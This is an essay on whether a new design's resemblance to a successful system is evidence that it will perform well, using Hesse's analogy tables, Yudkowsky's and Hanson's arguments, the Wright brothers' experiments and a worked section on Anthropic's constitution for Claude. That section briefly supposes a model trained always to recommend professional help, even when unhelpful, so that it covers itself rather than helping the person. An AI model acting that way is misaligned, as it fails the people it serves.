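# Whether analogies to successful systems give evidence about a new design's performance

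## How an argument from a successful system is built

An argument from analogy starts with known similarities between two things and concludes that they are alike in some further respect. Scientists, judges and politicians all argue this way. People who design or assess artificial intelligence (AI) do it often, because the system frequently does not exist yet, so nobody can observe how it performs. Some expect a network of simple units to think because the brain is such a network and thinks. Others expect a large group of AI programs to reach good decisions because markets do, or expect two programs arguing before a judge to bring out the truth because courts do. In each case, people conclude that a new system will work because it resembles one that already does.

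Philosophers, forecasters and engineers disagree about how much a new design's resemblance to a successful system supports the conclusion that the design will also perform well. Their disagreement is easier to follow when each part of the argument has a name.

### The parts and their names

Call the admired thing that already works the source system, S. Call the untried system whose performance someone wants to predict the new design, T. The argument then has four lines:

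1. S has features P.
2. S also has the virtue Q.
3. T has features P, or close counterparts of them.
4. So T will have Q, or something like Q.

Q is the projected property, the strength of the successful system that the arguer expects the new design to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls arguments of this form ampliative, meaning that the conclusion can be false even when every premise is true.

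Arguments of this form vary widely in how often their conclusions hold. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure under twisting by running water through a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern an ideal fluid and a twisted body. Within the limits of that idealisation, they can deduce the stresses from measurements in the pipes. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Both arguments fit the four-line form, so judging the strength of such an argument requires examining the particular systems and similarities it cites.

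The economist John Maynard Keynes supplied terms for this in 1921. His "positive analogy" is the list of features that S and T are known to share. His "negative analogy" is the list of known differences, which includes features that only S has and features that only T has. People can easily forget one of these two kinds. Someone comparing an AI judge with a human one will probably notice that the program has no legal training, but may forget that the program, unlike any human judge, can run as ten thousand identical copies that all make the same mistake.

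Keynes's "neutral analogy" covers the open features, which the successful system S has and the new design T may or may not have. One of these is the projected property, which the argument tries to show that T has. If nobody has run T, many features are open, and they may well include the ones that determine whether T has the projected property.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse put all this into a table with one column for each system. Reid's argument, for Mars, looks like this:

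| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| turns on an axis | turns on an axis |
| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| supports life | *may support life* |

Hesse called the likenesses across a row, such as the one between Earth's moon and the moons of Mars, "horizontal" relations. The "vertical" relations, down a column, are connections within one system, such as whatever a moon contributes to life on Earth. Reid's rows are all correct. His argument is weak in the column, because he gives little reason to think that a moon or a spin is what allows Earth to have living things on it. Likeness in features not known to produce the projected property is surface resemblance, which is easy to find. Adding "is roughly round" to both columns would lengthen the table without making life on Mars any likelier. Hesse's conditions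 for a good analogy depend largely on the vertical connections.

In a line of British cases, courts grouped situations by a legally relevant feature rather than by how alike they looked. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The court argued that the maker owed a duty of reasonable care because the harm was foreseeable and the consumer had no chance to examine the product first. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. The lift looks more like the crane than like the ginger beer, but the law grouped it with the ginger beer. The judges could do this with some confidence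 because they had said which feature the duty depended on, and so knew which difference would break the analogy. A person who says only that a new AI design is "like a court" has not said which feature the comparison depends on, so the audience cannot tell which differences would matter.

### Probable, or worth investigating

People can use a source system to argue either that the new design will probably have Q or that the idea is worth trying. These are quite different conclusions, and people often don't say which one they mean.

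The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes an analogy's conclusion more probable, so on his view support comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a "modal" sense of plausibility, in which an idea either passes a first screening or fails it. An idea that passes stands out from those that are merely possible and should be investigated. The physicist N. R. Campbell valued analogy for picking out such ideas. He wrote that many theories might have explained the laws of heat conduction, and that an analogy distinguished Fourier's from the rest. An AI laboratory is in a similar position because it can conceive of far more designs than it can build.

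Charles Darwin wrote to a colleague in 1860 that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants, together with what was known of the struggle for existence, made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable". He then proposed testing whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts, and he rested his case on those facts rather than on the analogy.

The discovery that meperidine relieves pain followed the same order. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against spasms when he saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Only morphine had been known to do that, and the two drugs had similar chemical structures. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it did. The curled tails were a good reason to run those tests,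 but they were far too weak as evidence to replace them.

If a design is wrongly judged "worth investigating", somebody loses the money spent on a prototype, but people may already depend on the system by the time "will probably be safe" turns out to be wrong. The word "promising" can mean either conclusion, so an arguer can defend the weaker one when challenged and return to the stronger one afterwards.

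Even the weak conclusion can do harm when people hold on to it for too long. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched spectral lines for the frequency patterns of a vibrating instrument. The analogy was useful because it gave them something definite to look for, but quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way. That analogy at least broke down, but a misleading analogy can also become accepted, so that researchers keep collecting the data that suit it.

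### How a resemblance becomes a promise

Enthusiasts for neural networks have said that these networks are decentralised, just like democracies. (A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training changes the strength of the connections.) The comparison with democracies contains most of the steps by which people go from a modest similarity to an expectation of success.

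An argument from a successful system starts with the choice of source. Stampedes, bank runs and traffic jams are all decentralised, but a person who wants to recommend neural networks chooses the one decentralised thing that the audience admires. The design is therefore certain to resemble a success, whatever its merits. In the political debate before the Gulf War of 1991, American hawks compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, and doves compared the Persian Gulf with Vietnam. Each side could point to real likenesses, but each had picked a source that people already associated with the verdict it wanted.

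After picking the source, the arguer decides which features to list and how finely to describe them. Almost any two systems with many parts will match if the description is coarse enough. For example, "decentralised" fits both voters and the units in a network only because it leaves out so much. Voters have interests, quarrel with one another and can remove a government, while a unit in a network adds up numbers and passes on a result.

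Then both things get the same name, such as "democratic", which hides the claim that they are alike. While one column of the table still reads "citizens vote" and the other "units sum their inputs", a reader can see that someone has claimed a likeness and should defend it.

When a new design is named after a successful system, people's good feelings about that system can carry over to the design. An argument that relies on those feelings instead of giving a reason why the design would work is an affective analogy. Emotion can be useful in an analogy when the aim is to infer an emotion, as in empathy, where a person understands what a friend is feeling by remembering a similar situation and how it felt. But with a new design the aim is to infer performance, and people's warmth towards democracy has no bearing on how accurately a network will classify images.

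Affective analogies for AI have often grouped one set of qualities on a dark side and the opposite set on a light side. In these analogies, old and discredited designs are top-down, centralised, logical, serial, rigid and deterministic, while the new approach is bottom-up, distributed, fuzzy, parallel, flexible and random. The old designs come to stand for control and uniformity, and the new one for freedom and individuality.

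A few of these pairs describe real engineering choices. For example, whether a program runs its steps in sequence or in parallel measurably affects its speed. But the choices are independent, so a parallel program can be deterministic and a distributed one can be rigid. Which pole is better also depends on the task. A payroll system, for instance, should not behave randomly. Packaging the pairs together hides these distinctions, and a design with one of the light qualities gets credit for all of them, including some, like freedom, that are not properties of a program.

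People also argue from failed systems, reasoning that because the old systems were logical and disappointed people, a system that is not logical should succeed. That inference fails because there are many ways to not be logical, and most of them produce nothing useful. Newspapers reported promises based on such reasoning, and when the results did not arrive, some readers made the same mistake in the opposite direction by concluding that AI must be a century away. A bad argument for a design is not evidence that the design will fail. Neural networks later succeeded, whether or not their resemblance to democracy had anything to do with it.

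What remains is to leave out the known differences. This takes no false statement. The arguer lists the likenesses and stops.

### A worked case: the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude on

Anthropic, an American AI company, trains its model Claude with the help of a document that it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), runs to 84 pages. It describes in detail the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have, and states that it plays a crucial role in training. According to Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, creating and grading the examples from which a model learns is a more important use of such documents than having the model read them as instructions.

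The word "constitution" already suggests to readers part of an argument that Claude will behave well because countries with constitutions are well governed. The document does not make this argument, but this section sets it out in full because the word suggests it. The projected property is holding the powerful to stated limits, which is what people most admire in national constitutions. The right-hand column gives Hesse's vertical connection, which is how each feature contributes to that virtue in a state.

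| | National constitution | Claude's constitution | What the feature contributes in a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared features** | | | |
| Founding text in ordinary language | Yes | Yes | Citizens can compare conduct with the text |
| Precedence over other rules | Ordinary law must conform | Other guidance and training should conform | Opponents of a law have something to appeal to |
| Order of authority | Allots powers to separate institutions | Ranks Anthropic, then businesses that deploy Claude, then users | Institutions can check one another, if they are separate |
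| **Known differences** | | | |
| Who writes, applies and interprets it | Different groups | One company | Nobody judges their own case |
| Outside enforcement | Courts, in many countries | None under the document itself | Breaking the limits has a price |
| Amendment | Usually hard | The company revises the text as it sees fit | Limits outlast the people who find them inconvenient |
| Reach | The whole state | General-access Claude models | Rulers cannot step outside it |
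| How the text takes effect | People read it and decide whether to obey | Training shapes the model's dispositions | No counterpart |
| **Open features** | | | |
| Conduct under pressure | Varies; history provides a record | Short record | Limits matter most when someone wants to break them |
| Rank order among lower rules | Courts work it out | Unclear | Officials cannot pick the rule that suits them |
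| **Projected property** | | | |
| Holds the powerful to stated limits | Often, where others enforce it | *Inferred* | |

The two documents do share features. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls Anthropic's document "a constitution of sorts" because it names a final authority and ranks those whom Claude should heed. But most of the contributions in the right-hand column come from rows where the two documents differ, which weakens the analogy. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder 2026) argues that in a constitutional state different groups write, enforce and interpret the laws, while Anthropic drafts, implements and revises its document and decides how it applies to products. Calling that document a constitution, the paper argues, gives it the appearance of public legitimacy without the accountability.

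Claude's constitution also differs from the United States Constitution in how it can be amended. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi writes that the US Constitution's power lies in people's respect for it and in the difficulty of changing it. Anthropic has not stated who must approve changes to Claude's constitution. Thezvi thinks it is far too early to make that document hard to amend, which seems right for a second draft on a very hard subject. But this means it cannot yet have the power that comes from being hard to amend.

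Askell and colleagues state that Claude's constitution covers the mainline, general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. According to Klaassen and Schroeder, one consequence is that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", as an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* adds that the document is in practice a training tool and creates no legal liability, so its broad ethical language can raise false expectations. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* includes the complaint that the ranking of Anthropic's various guidelines is unclear.

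Near the end, Askell and colleagues explain that they chose the word "constitution" because it was the best term available, though not a perfect one. They mean a document in natural language that creates something, often gives it a purpose, and sets up its relations to others. The document also has final authority, so it overrides any conflicting instruction, and later guidance has to fit both its wording and its spirit. They do not mean a rigid legal document or a fixed set of rules to be applied mechanically. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic makes the same disclaimer and adds that legal constitutions need not be rigid either. Askell and colleagues say the sense they want is closer to a person's constitution, meaning someone's fundamental nature, and they compare the text to a trellis that supports growth rather than a cage.

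That is a more careful treatment of a borrowed name than most designs receive, but the word "constitution" still draws on two source systems. The idea of final authority over other rules comes from the state, while the idea of a fundamental nature comes from the person, whose constitution in that sense nobody drafts or amends. A reader can switch between the two meanings without noticing. Carlsmith, speaking for himself and not the company, grants that the word can mislead and says that analysis should not depend on it. "Model spec", the term that the rival company OpenAI uses, would do as well. He suggests thinking of the document as more of a guide to raising the model than a law for it to follow. This is also an analogy, with parents and children as its source.

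Askell and colleagues give two reasons for expecting their approach to work, and neither relies on the success of states. The first is an analogy with experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use judgement without a checklist. Claude is highly capable, they argue, so it too should use judgement. The second is their current understanding that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour can change its wider picture of itself. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that does the person no good, might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Researchers can test this claim by training models with and without this rule, and the result would be evidence for or against the design whatever the document was called.

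They also list differences unprompted, which people who argue from analogy seldom do. They hope that Claude will work as a good person works for an employer whose mission that person believes in, but they note that Claude's rights and freedoms, compensation and consent differ from an employee's.

The row on how the text takes effect shows that known differences can favour the new design. A national constitution has no direct influence on the character of the officials who read it. Anthropic's document has some influence on Claude's character through training, and if the training works well, Claude may need less outside enforcement than a minister does. The strength of the comparison with a state therefore depends on which property is being projected. The comparison is a weak argument that the document will restrain Anthropic, because Anthropic's arrangement lacks the features that restrain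 a government. It is close to irrelevant to whether the document will make Claude behave well, and the criticisms by Klaassen and Schroeder do not settle that question either. The evidence for that has to come from Claude itself, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the text.

### Why such arguments persuade

Psychologists divide the use of an analogy into stages. A person retrieves a similar case from memory, maps it onto the present one and draws inferences, and then evaluates those inferences. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, point out that in an argument the speaker usually supplies both cases, so the audience doesn't have to retrieve one. An experiment published by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in 1980 gives an idea of how much difference this makes.

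Gick and Holyoak gave people a hard puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different sides so that they meet at the tumour. Only 10% of those who simply read the puzzle solved it. About 30% solved it after first reading a story with different content but the same kind of solution, such as one in which a general splits up an army and has the parts converge on a fortress. When the experimenters hinted that the earlier story might help, the figure rose to around 90%. Most people remembered the story and could use it, but didn't think of it without the hint.

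These puzzles had correct answers, so the numbers do not measure persuasion. Still, they suggest why the person who supplies the comparison has an advantage. Listeners easily follow an analogy they are given, but they are much less likely to think of a rival source system that supports the opposite conclusion.

People tend to recall cases that look like the new one. In early studies, including one by Dedre Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus in 1993, researchers gave people cases to remember, later presented new cases and observed which old ones they recalled. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, summarises the results. People mostly recalled cases that shared surface details and missed those with the same underlying relations, which would have helped them. The 1993 paper was subtitled *Separating retrievability from inferential soundness*, and the same distinction matters for AI designs.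 How readily a design reminds people of the brain or of a court is little evidence of whether the comparison is sound.

Critics replied that memorising a researcher's stories is nothing like ordinary life. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar found in 2000 that people produce many more analogies when they have a point to argue than when they face a memory test. Others suspected that these people were inventing analogies on the spot rather than recalling them. Trench and Minervino therefore ran a test in 2015 with popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that the participants had already seen. Participants read about a situation analogous to one in a film and had to build a persuasive analogy for it. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% retrieved the film and used it, compared with 30% when it did not, although the deeper relations fitted in both conditions. This experiment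 is the closest to the subject of this report because the participants' task was to persuade.

Gentner and Smith, however, describe listeners as highly selective about what they infer from an analogy. Their example compares carbon dioxide in the atmosphere with water in a bathtub, which rises as long as more flows in than drains out. People infer that carbon dioxide will keep rising while emissions exceed removal, but not that bubble bath would improve the atmosphere, because bubble bath has no connection with the inflow and the drain. People prefer to match whole systems of connected relations, and when part of the system is missing from the new case, they fill it in.

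That habit is sensible, and it also explains why a name like "court" is persuasive. The word suggests a system in which advocates, evidence, a judge and appeals are connected, so a listener who finds the first few in an AI design will assume that its verdicts are sound too. But those are vertical connections in the source system, and nobody has yet checked that they hold in the AI design.

People should catch false inferences when they evaluate an analogy, but for new designs they often cannot. The most obvious test is whether the inference is true, and Gentner and Smith note that people cannot apply this test immediately to a prediction. They can still judge how easily the idea adapts to the new case, whether it bears on their goals and how much new knowledge it might yield. A confident forecast about an untried AI system can score well on all three and still be wrong.

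The arguer's aims reinforce this tendency. Greater overall similarity between the two cases does not always make an argument more persuasive, because persuasion also depends on the feelings the source arouses. The system most similar to a new AI program is usually an earlier program, perhaps one with a mediocre record. Comparing the new program to that one would be more informative than comparing it to a parliament, but much less stirring.

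Gentner notes, however, that surface and structure often go together in ordinary life, so a case that looks similar is often similar in the ways that matter. She adds that people get better at recalling cases by structure alone as they gain expertise in a field, perhaps because learning its technical terms gives them categories for the relations. Both effects depend on experience with the kind of thing in question, which is scarce when the design is new.

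## The view that resemblance is no evidence until the design's own workings are explained

Some people hold that a new design's resemblance to a successful system gives no reason to expect good performance until someone can explain how the design itself would produce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, defended a view close to this in a 2008 series of essays that includes *Failure By Affective Analogy*. Among other things, he criticized the expectation that a neural network would become intelligent because the brain is also a large network of neurons.

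### The chip and the abacus

An abacus and a computer chip can both add, but the chip adds because of how its transistors, which are tiny switches, connect to one another, not because the beads of solder on its circuit board look a little like the beads of an abacus. To add two binary digits, one group of transistors produces the digit to write down, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Another group produces the digit to carry, which is 1 when both inputs are 1. Repeating this column by column, with the carried digits included, adds numbers of any length. An engineer who knows this can prove, before anyone makes the chip, that it will add correctly as long as each transistor works as specified.

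The proof makes no use of abacuses, and the chip would add just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. Yudkowsky thinks every system likewise does what it does because of its own parts. An alchemist who put a yellow glaze on lead made it look more like gold but didn't change the metal underneath.

He also points out that an analogy gives a designer no way to trace a failure. If a chip gives 5 as the sum of 2 and 2, its designer can follow the signals through the circuit and find the bad connection. Someone who builds a big network because brains are big networks, and discovers that it isn't intelligent, can't find the mistake by inspecting the parts, because the mistake was in the inference.

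The abacus example, however, shows only that the successful system does not cause the new design's performance, which nobody disputes. One thing can be evidence about another without affecting it. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, for example, that is some reason to distrust another from the same batch. So the view also needs the claim that people who argue from a likeness usually don't know whether the shared features are the ones that produce the property they predict for the new design. Yudkowsky's essays contain three tests for whether they know this.

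### Three tests

One test of a prediction is how surprised a person could fairly be if it failed. If Mercury turned up next year in the orbit of Mars, astronomers would be rightly astonished, because they have centuries of observation and a very well confirmed theory of gravity. Yudkowsky compares them with someone who expects house prices to rise next year only because they have not fallen in twenty years. That person may be right but has no grounds for astonishment if prices fall. Yudkowsky thinks that most arguments from resemblance are like the one about house prices.

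This test identifies strong arguments, but an argument that fails it may still provide some evidence. Dark clouds, for example, are evidence of rain, even though someone who sees them and puts the chance of rain at 70% should not be astonished if the afternoon stays dry.

A stricter test is to explain the design to someone who has never seen the system it resembles. Yudkowsky imagines the Wright brothers talking to a person who has never seen a bird. They can say that flying means a heavy machine leaves the ground and travels through the air without support, and that its moving wings hold it up by pushing air downwards. He also imagines an entrepreneur who estimates how many signals cross the connections of a human brain each second, buys a computer that performs as many operations, and expects it to be intelligent. When someone who has never seen a brain asks why 10<sup>17</sup> operations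 per second should be exactly the right number, the entrepreneur has no answer, and can explain "human-equivalent intelligence" only by pointing to a human.

One reader of the essays objected to that last demand, arguing that nobody would talk about intelligence if there were no brains, just as nobody would talk about life if there were no organisms, and that biologists do well enough by checking their accounts against real organisms. The reader seems right, and there is nothing wrong with using a human as an example of the result one wants. The entrepreneur's mistake is to treat the human as the reason to expect that result from the computer.

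Yudkowsky also asks why people compare their networks with a human brain rather than an earthworm's. Earthworms have neurons too, so neurons alone cannot explain why humans are so much cleverer. The same question applies to other source systems. A show trial has a prosecutor, a defendant and a judge, so an AI design that borrows only those roles from the courts resembles a show trial as much as a fair one.

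He suggests that the brain may owe its abilities to the enormous amount of natural selection that shaped it. Evolution may have used neurons only because it could not switch to a better material, which would have taken many changes at once. Someone who copied the neurons would then have copied the material but not the cause of the brain's abilities. Neural networks have since succeeded anyway. The earthworm example shows only that neurons are not enough, and they may still help. A person can meet the challenge by identifying what human brains have that worms' brains lack and showing that the new design has it too.

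Several readers asked who had argued so crudely. They thought most people who worked with neural networks were trying out simulated neurons on particular problems or studying what small networks could do with data. They also mentioned the Blue Brain project, whose researchers were simulating brain tissue a few neurons at a time and checking at each stage that the simulation responded as real tissue does. Yudkowsky named one company, Artificial Development, which he said had received millions of dollars, and said he believed such reasoning had been popular in the 1980s. One objector then accepted that some people had reasoned this way, but one company is weak evidence that the mistake was common. Yudkowsky also said he had nothing but respect for researchers who knew what their methods could and couldn't do.

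### When analogies fail, and why mathematics is an exception

Yudkowsky accepts that some analogies work. Someone who has crossed a river on a fallen log can reasonably expect to cross it on another log. He calls this kind of reasoning a very weak form of understanding, which is milder than calling it no evidence at all. He says an analogy is more likely to fail when the two things are complex or unlike each other, when success depends on complicated machinery, when only a narrow range of conditions leads to success, and when the person arguing has a shallow understanding of the things compared.

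The log does well on all of these, since it has no moving parts and almost any log of the right length and strength will do. Computer programs are at the other extreme. A program that doesn't use chance gives the same result every time it runs on the same data, but changing a single digit of the data can produce a completely unrelated result. Two programs could therefore match in a million places and still perform differently because of one place where they don't. A new AI design tends to do badly on this list, because it has many parts and few people could say what makes a brain or a court work well.

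He makes an exception for mathematics, where analogies often work. In the 1730s Leonhard Euler wanted to find the sum of the infinite series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. A polynomial is a product of factors, one for each of its roots, and Euler treated the sine function as a polynomial with infinitely many roots. This gave him π²/6. Nothing guaranteed that a rule for finitely many roots would hold for infinitely many, so he compared the answer with a numerical estimate of the sum. He later proved it in another way, after which the analogy no longer mattered. Mathematicians also find out quickly which analogies were good, and they can see all of what they are comparing, whereas a person who admires the brain sees mostly its surface.

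Other readers replied that people can use analogies in the same way outside mathematics. Birds fly by flapping their wings, so it is sensible to try flapping wings on a flying machine, as long as nobody assumes they will work. Yudkowsky more or less agrees. In *Failure By Affective Analogy*, he grants that flapping wings were "worth trying once" but thinks people should notice when such attempts keep failing. So they disagree only about whether a resemblance can also make success more likely.

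### What the Wright brothers took from birds

Flight is also Yudkowsky's main historical example. People built machines with flapping wings because birds flap, and the machines did not fly. He writes that the Wright brothers calculated that their aeroplane would fly before it did, and that their reasoning did not rely on its likeness to a bird. He allows that they looked at birds, but is fairly confident that their final calculations did not involve them. The brothers' surviving letters and recollections are enough to check this.

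Flying animals gave the Wright brothers a reason to try. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899* quotes Wilbur Wright's explanation that insects, fishes, reptiles, birds and mammals, creatures "of the most dissimilar bodily structures", were flying every day, so it was reasonable to suppose that men might fly too. This analogy is much better than the argument from flapping. The animals differ so much that flight cannot depend on having one kind of body, which makes it less likely that some peculiarity of humans rules it out. Wilbur still expected serious difficulties and concluded only that the problem was worth studying.

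Birds may also have given the Wright brothers their method of control. When a gust tipped his glider sideways, the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had kept his balance by shifting his body. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur Wright (1900) told Chanute, an American engineer, that buzzards seemed to right themselves by twisting their wingtips in opposite directions. He planned to use the same "torsion principle" in his glider.

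Orville Wright later said he could think of nothing original that he and Wilbur had learned from birds. Callander (1989), in *The Critical Twist*, quotes him comparing it to learning magic from a magician, where people who already know the trick notice things they would otherwise have missed. The dates are compatible with his account, since Wilbur flew a kite with twisting wings in the summer of 1899, months before he wrote to Chanute. But by then Wilbur had also been watching birds and had read a book on how their wings move. It is hard to say whether the bird-watching or the idea of twisting the wings came first, though Wilbur's letter is much closer to the events than Orville's denial.

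Even if the idea came from buzzards, the brothers had to find a way to build it. Orville proposed wings that turned on geared axles, which Wilbur thought would be too heavy. Then, while twisting a small paper box in the bicycle shop, Wilbur saw that a pair of wings, one above the other, could twist in the same way. Twisting was not enough by itself, and in trials the gliders slid sideways until the brothers added a movable rudder. They did not get the controls fully right until 1905.

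Birds were much less help with lift. The brothers designed their early gliders from Lilienthal's published tables, and the gliders disappointed them. By those tables, the 1900 machine should have stayed up at an angle of 3 degrees in a wind of about 21 miles per hour. Wilbur Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, reported that with a man aboard it needed nearly 20 degrees, even at 25 miles per hour. According to NASA, the American space agency, the 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted. Engineers then calculated lift as

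L = k × S × V² × C

where S is the area of the wing, V is the speed of the air, C is a number from Lilienthal's tables for the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for air pressure known as Smeaton's coefficient. The accepted value of k was 0.005, and the brothers' own trials suggested about 0.0033. That correction lowers the predicted lift by a third, which still leaves it at twice what they had measured. Something else had to be wrong as well.

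To find out, they built a wind tunnel in late 1901, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end. They tested more than 200 surfaces in it, including models of Lilienthal's bird-like wings, according to the National Park Service's *Wind Tunnel Tests, 1901*. NASA adds that they chose about 30 designs for closer study and changed one feature at a time, so that any difference in lift had to come from that feature. The bird-like wing was now judged by its measured lift, like the other designs, and it did not do especially well. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the brothers found to their surprise that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct and that Smeaton's coefficient was wrong, but also that the curve of Lilienthal's wings was inefficient. Orville was harsher in a 1919 letter published by Shapell, an American manuscript collection. He called the existing tables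 "entirely unreliable" and said that the wind tunnel work had made the powered machine possible.

The Wright brothers tried two analogies when designing their propellers. Orville Wright, in *How We Made The First Flight*, recalled that they had hoped to take the formulas for ships' propellers and substitute air pressure for water pressure. But the formulas only summarised trials at sea, and the brothers found no way to adapt them to air. They then treated a propeller as a wing that travels along a spiral path. This took a couple of months of argument to work out, but it succeeded because a propeller blade and a wing get their force from the air in the same way, and the brothers already had the measurements for wings.

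In 1913, Orville recalled that the brothers had been confident their machine would fly because of their calculations, which were based on the wind-tunnel tables, and their three years of practice balancing gliders. He did not mention birds. So Yudkowsky is right about why the brothers expected to succeed, but his account leaves out how much a source system can contribute earlier. As with meperidine, a resemblance suggested what to test, and the results then gave reason to believe the design would work.

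### Designs that work before anyone understands them

The Wrights' tables also raise a difficulty for the view, because they showed the brothers how much each model lifted at each angle but not why. *The Wind and Beyond* (NASA, 2023), a history of aerodynamics, records that Lilienthal had shown that a curved wing lifts more than a flat plate of the same size but could not say why, and that practice in aeronautics sometimes ran ahead of theory. The Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloon flew even though they wrongly believed that smoke lifted it. It rose because hot air is lighter than the air around it. If people had to understand a design's workings before they could expect anything of it, they would have had to dismiss some designs that worked.

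An explanation can also mislead. Many people took Isaac Newton's calculations to mean that the lift on a plate grows with the square of its angle to the wind. At 3 degrees, or about 0.05 radians, that rule gives roughly a twentieth of the lift that simple proportion would, other things being equal. By that rule, a flying machine would need impossibly large and heavy wings. More than a century passed before George Cayley, an English pioneer of aviation, showed that simple proportion was correct. In the meantime, anyone who had watched a buzzard soar had some reason to doubt the calculation.

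A defender of the view can answer that it concerns what people are entitled to expect, not what can work. The Montgolfiers were lucky in their theory, and luck is unreliable. Early designers who shaped wings without any theory sometimes did well but often did extremely badly, and some of the failures were fatal. This is a fair answer, but the Wrights were not merely lucky, since their confidence came from measurements. The view is more convincing if tests of a design, or of its parts, can take the place of an explanation.

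With that change, it is a sensible rule for deciding whether to trust a system that has already been built. It is less useful to a laboratory choosing which of a hundred untested ideas to build, because there may not yet be a full explanation or a measurement for any of them. In that case, a resemblance can favour one idea over another only if people can know that the shared features matter without fully understanding how the design works.

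## The view that resemblance counts when the shared features determine the result

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), Robin Hanson, an economist who shared a blog with Yudkowsky, objected to contrasting surface likeness with inner workings. He argued that no feature is deep or shallow in itself, only relevant or irrelevant to a purpose.

His example was a hammer. A person can work out how hard it hits from its length, the mass of its head and the share of energy lost in recoil, and can ignore its other features. Whether it is comfortable to hold depends on the handle's thickness, its friction and how well it absorbs shock. How hard it is to carry around depends on its volume and mass, and how well it works as a wall decoration depends on its texture and colours. If a hammer and a mask have similar textures and colours, the resemblance is relevant to someone decorating a wall, though it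 is superficial to someone packing a toolkit.

Hanson calls each of these short lists an abstraction, which leaves out some details to emphasise others. He considers an analogy bad if its abstraction gives too little insight for the purpose. The Wright brothers' comparison of a propeller with a wing meets his standard, because it captured what they needed to calculate the force. One reader doubted that Hanson's abstractions really differed from analogies. Perhaps they don't, but his version requires people to name the purpose of the comparison.

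The purpose of a comparison doesn't determine which abstraction to use. To predict how the creation of machine minds would go, Hanson wanted to use studies of innovation and economic growth, in which the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are the relevantly similar cases. Yudkowsky preferred to think in terms of optimisation, the search for whatever best achieves a goal. They could agree that only relevant features count and still expect quite different futures. The hammer is an easy example because people already know what makes it hit hard. With a new AI design, they have to find out which features matter, and philosophers have looked for general ways to do so.

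### Why counting likenesses fails

Counting shared properties is the simplest way to judge an analogy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why it doesn't work. Mill suggested that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they will agree in another is 0.9, provided that people know both things fairly well. The first problem is that there is no fixed way to count properties, so "has two sides that argue" could be one likeness between a court and an AI system or a dozen. The second is that the known properties are not a random sample, because someone who favours the analogy will list likenesses and a critic will list differences.

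Even likenesses that nobody disputes may give no evidence of further likeness. In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein compared the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "has the same length as" among line segments. The two relations have exactly the same logical form: everything matches itself, if A matches B then B matches A, and if A matches B and B matches C then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that line segments of the same length do so too.

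A better measure of overall likeness would not help either. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, Davies and Russell (1987) imagine someone who examines one red robin and finds that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak is scratched. That person can reasonably expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak, but not a scratched beak. Both predictions compare the same two birds, so no score for the birds' overall likeness can explain why one prediction is better. The explanation has to involve the property being predicted.

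Logic textbooks give other guidelines too. For example, an analogy is stronger when its conclusion is modest and weaker when people know little about the things being compared. These guidelines can conflict. The philosopher Susan Stebbing thought Reid's argument for life on other planets was not implausible, because its conclusion was modest, but Mill dismissed it because people knew so little about the planets.

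### Criteria that look at causes and structure

Hesse required the vertical connections, which link features within the source system, to be causal. She also rejected analogies in which the new system lacks an essential feature of the source. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, gives Hesse's example of a person who wonders whether there are humans on the moon because the earth and the moon are both round. The argument fails both requirements because being round does not keep people alive, and the moon lacks the earth's atmosphere, which does.

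Hesse's conditions would also have excluded a very good guess by Benjamin Franklin. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as giving light, moving in a crooked line, passing through metals and killing animals. He knew that metal points attract the electrical fluid, so he suggested that they would attract lightning too and asked for an experiment. He knew that this thirteenth property went together with the other twelve in the electrical fluid, but he knew of no causal connection between them.

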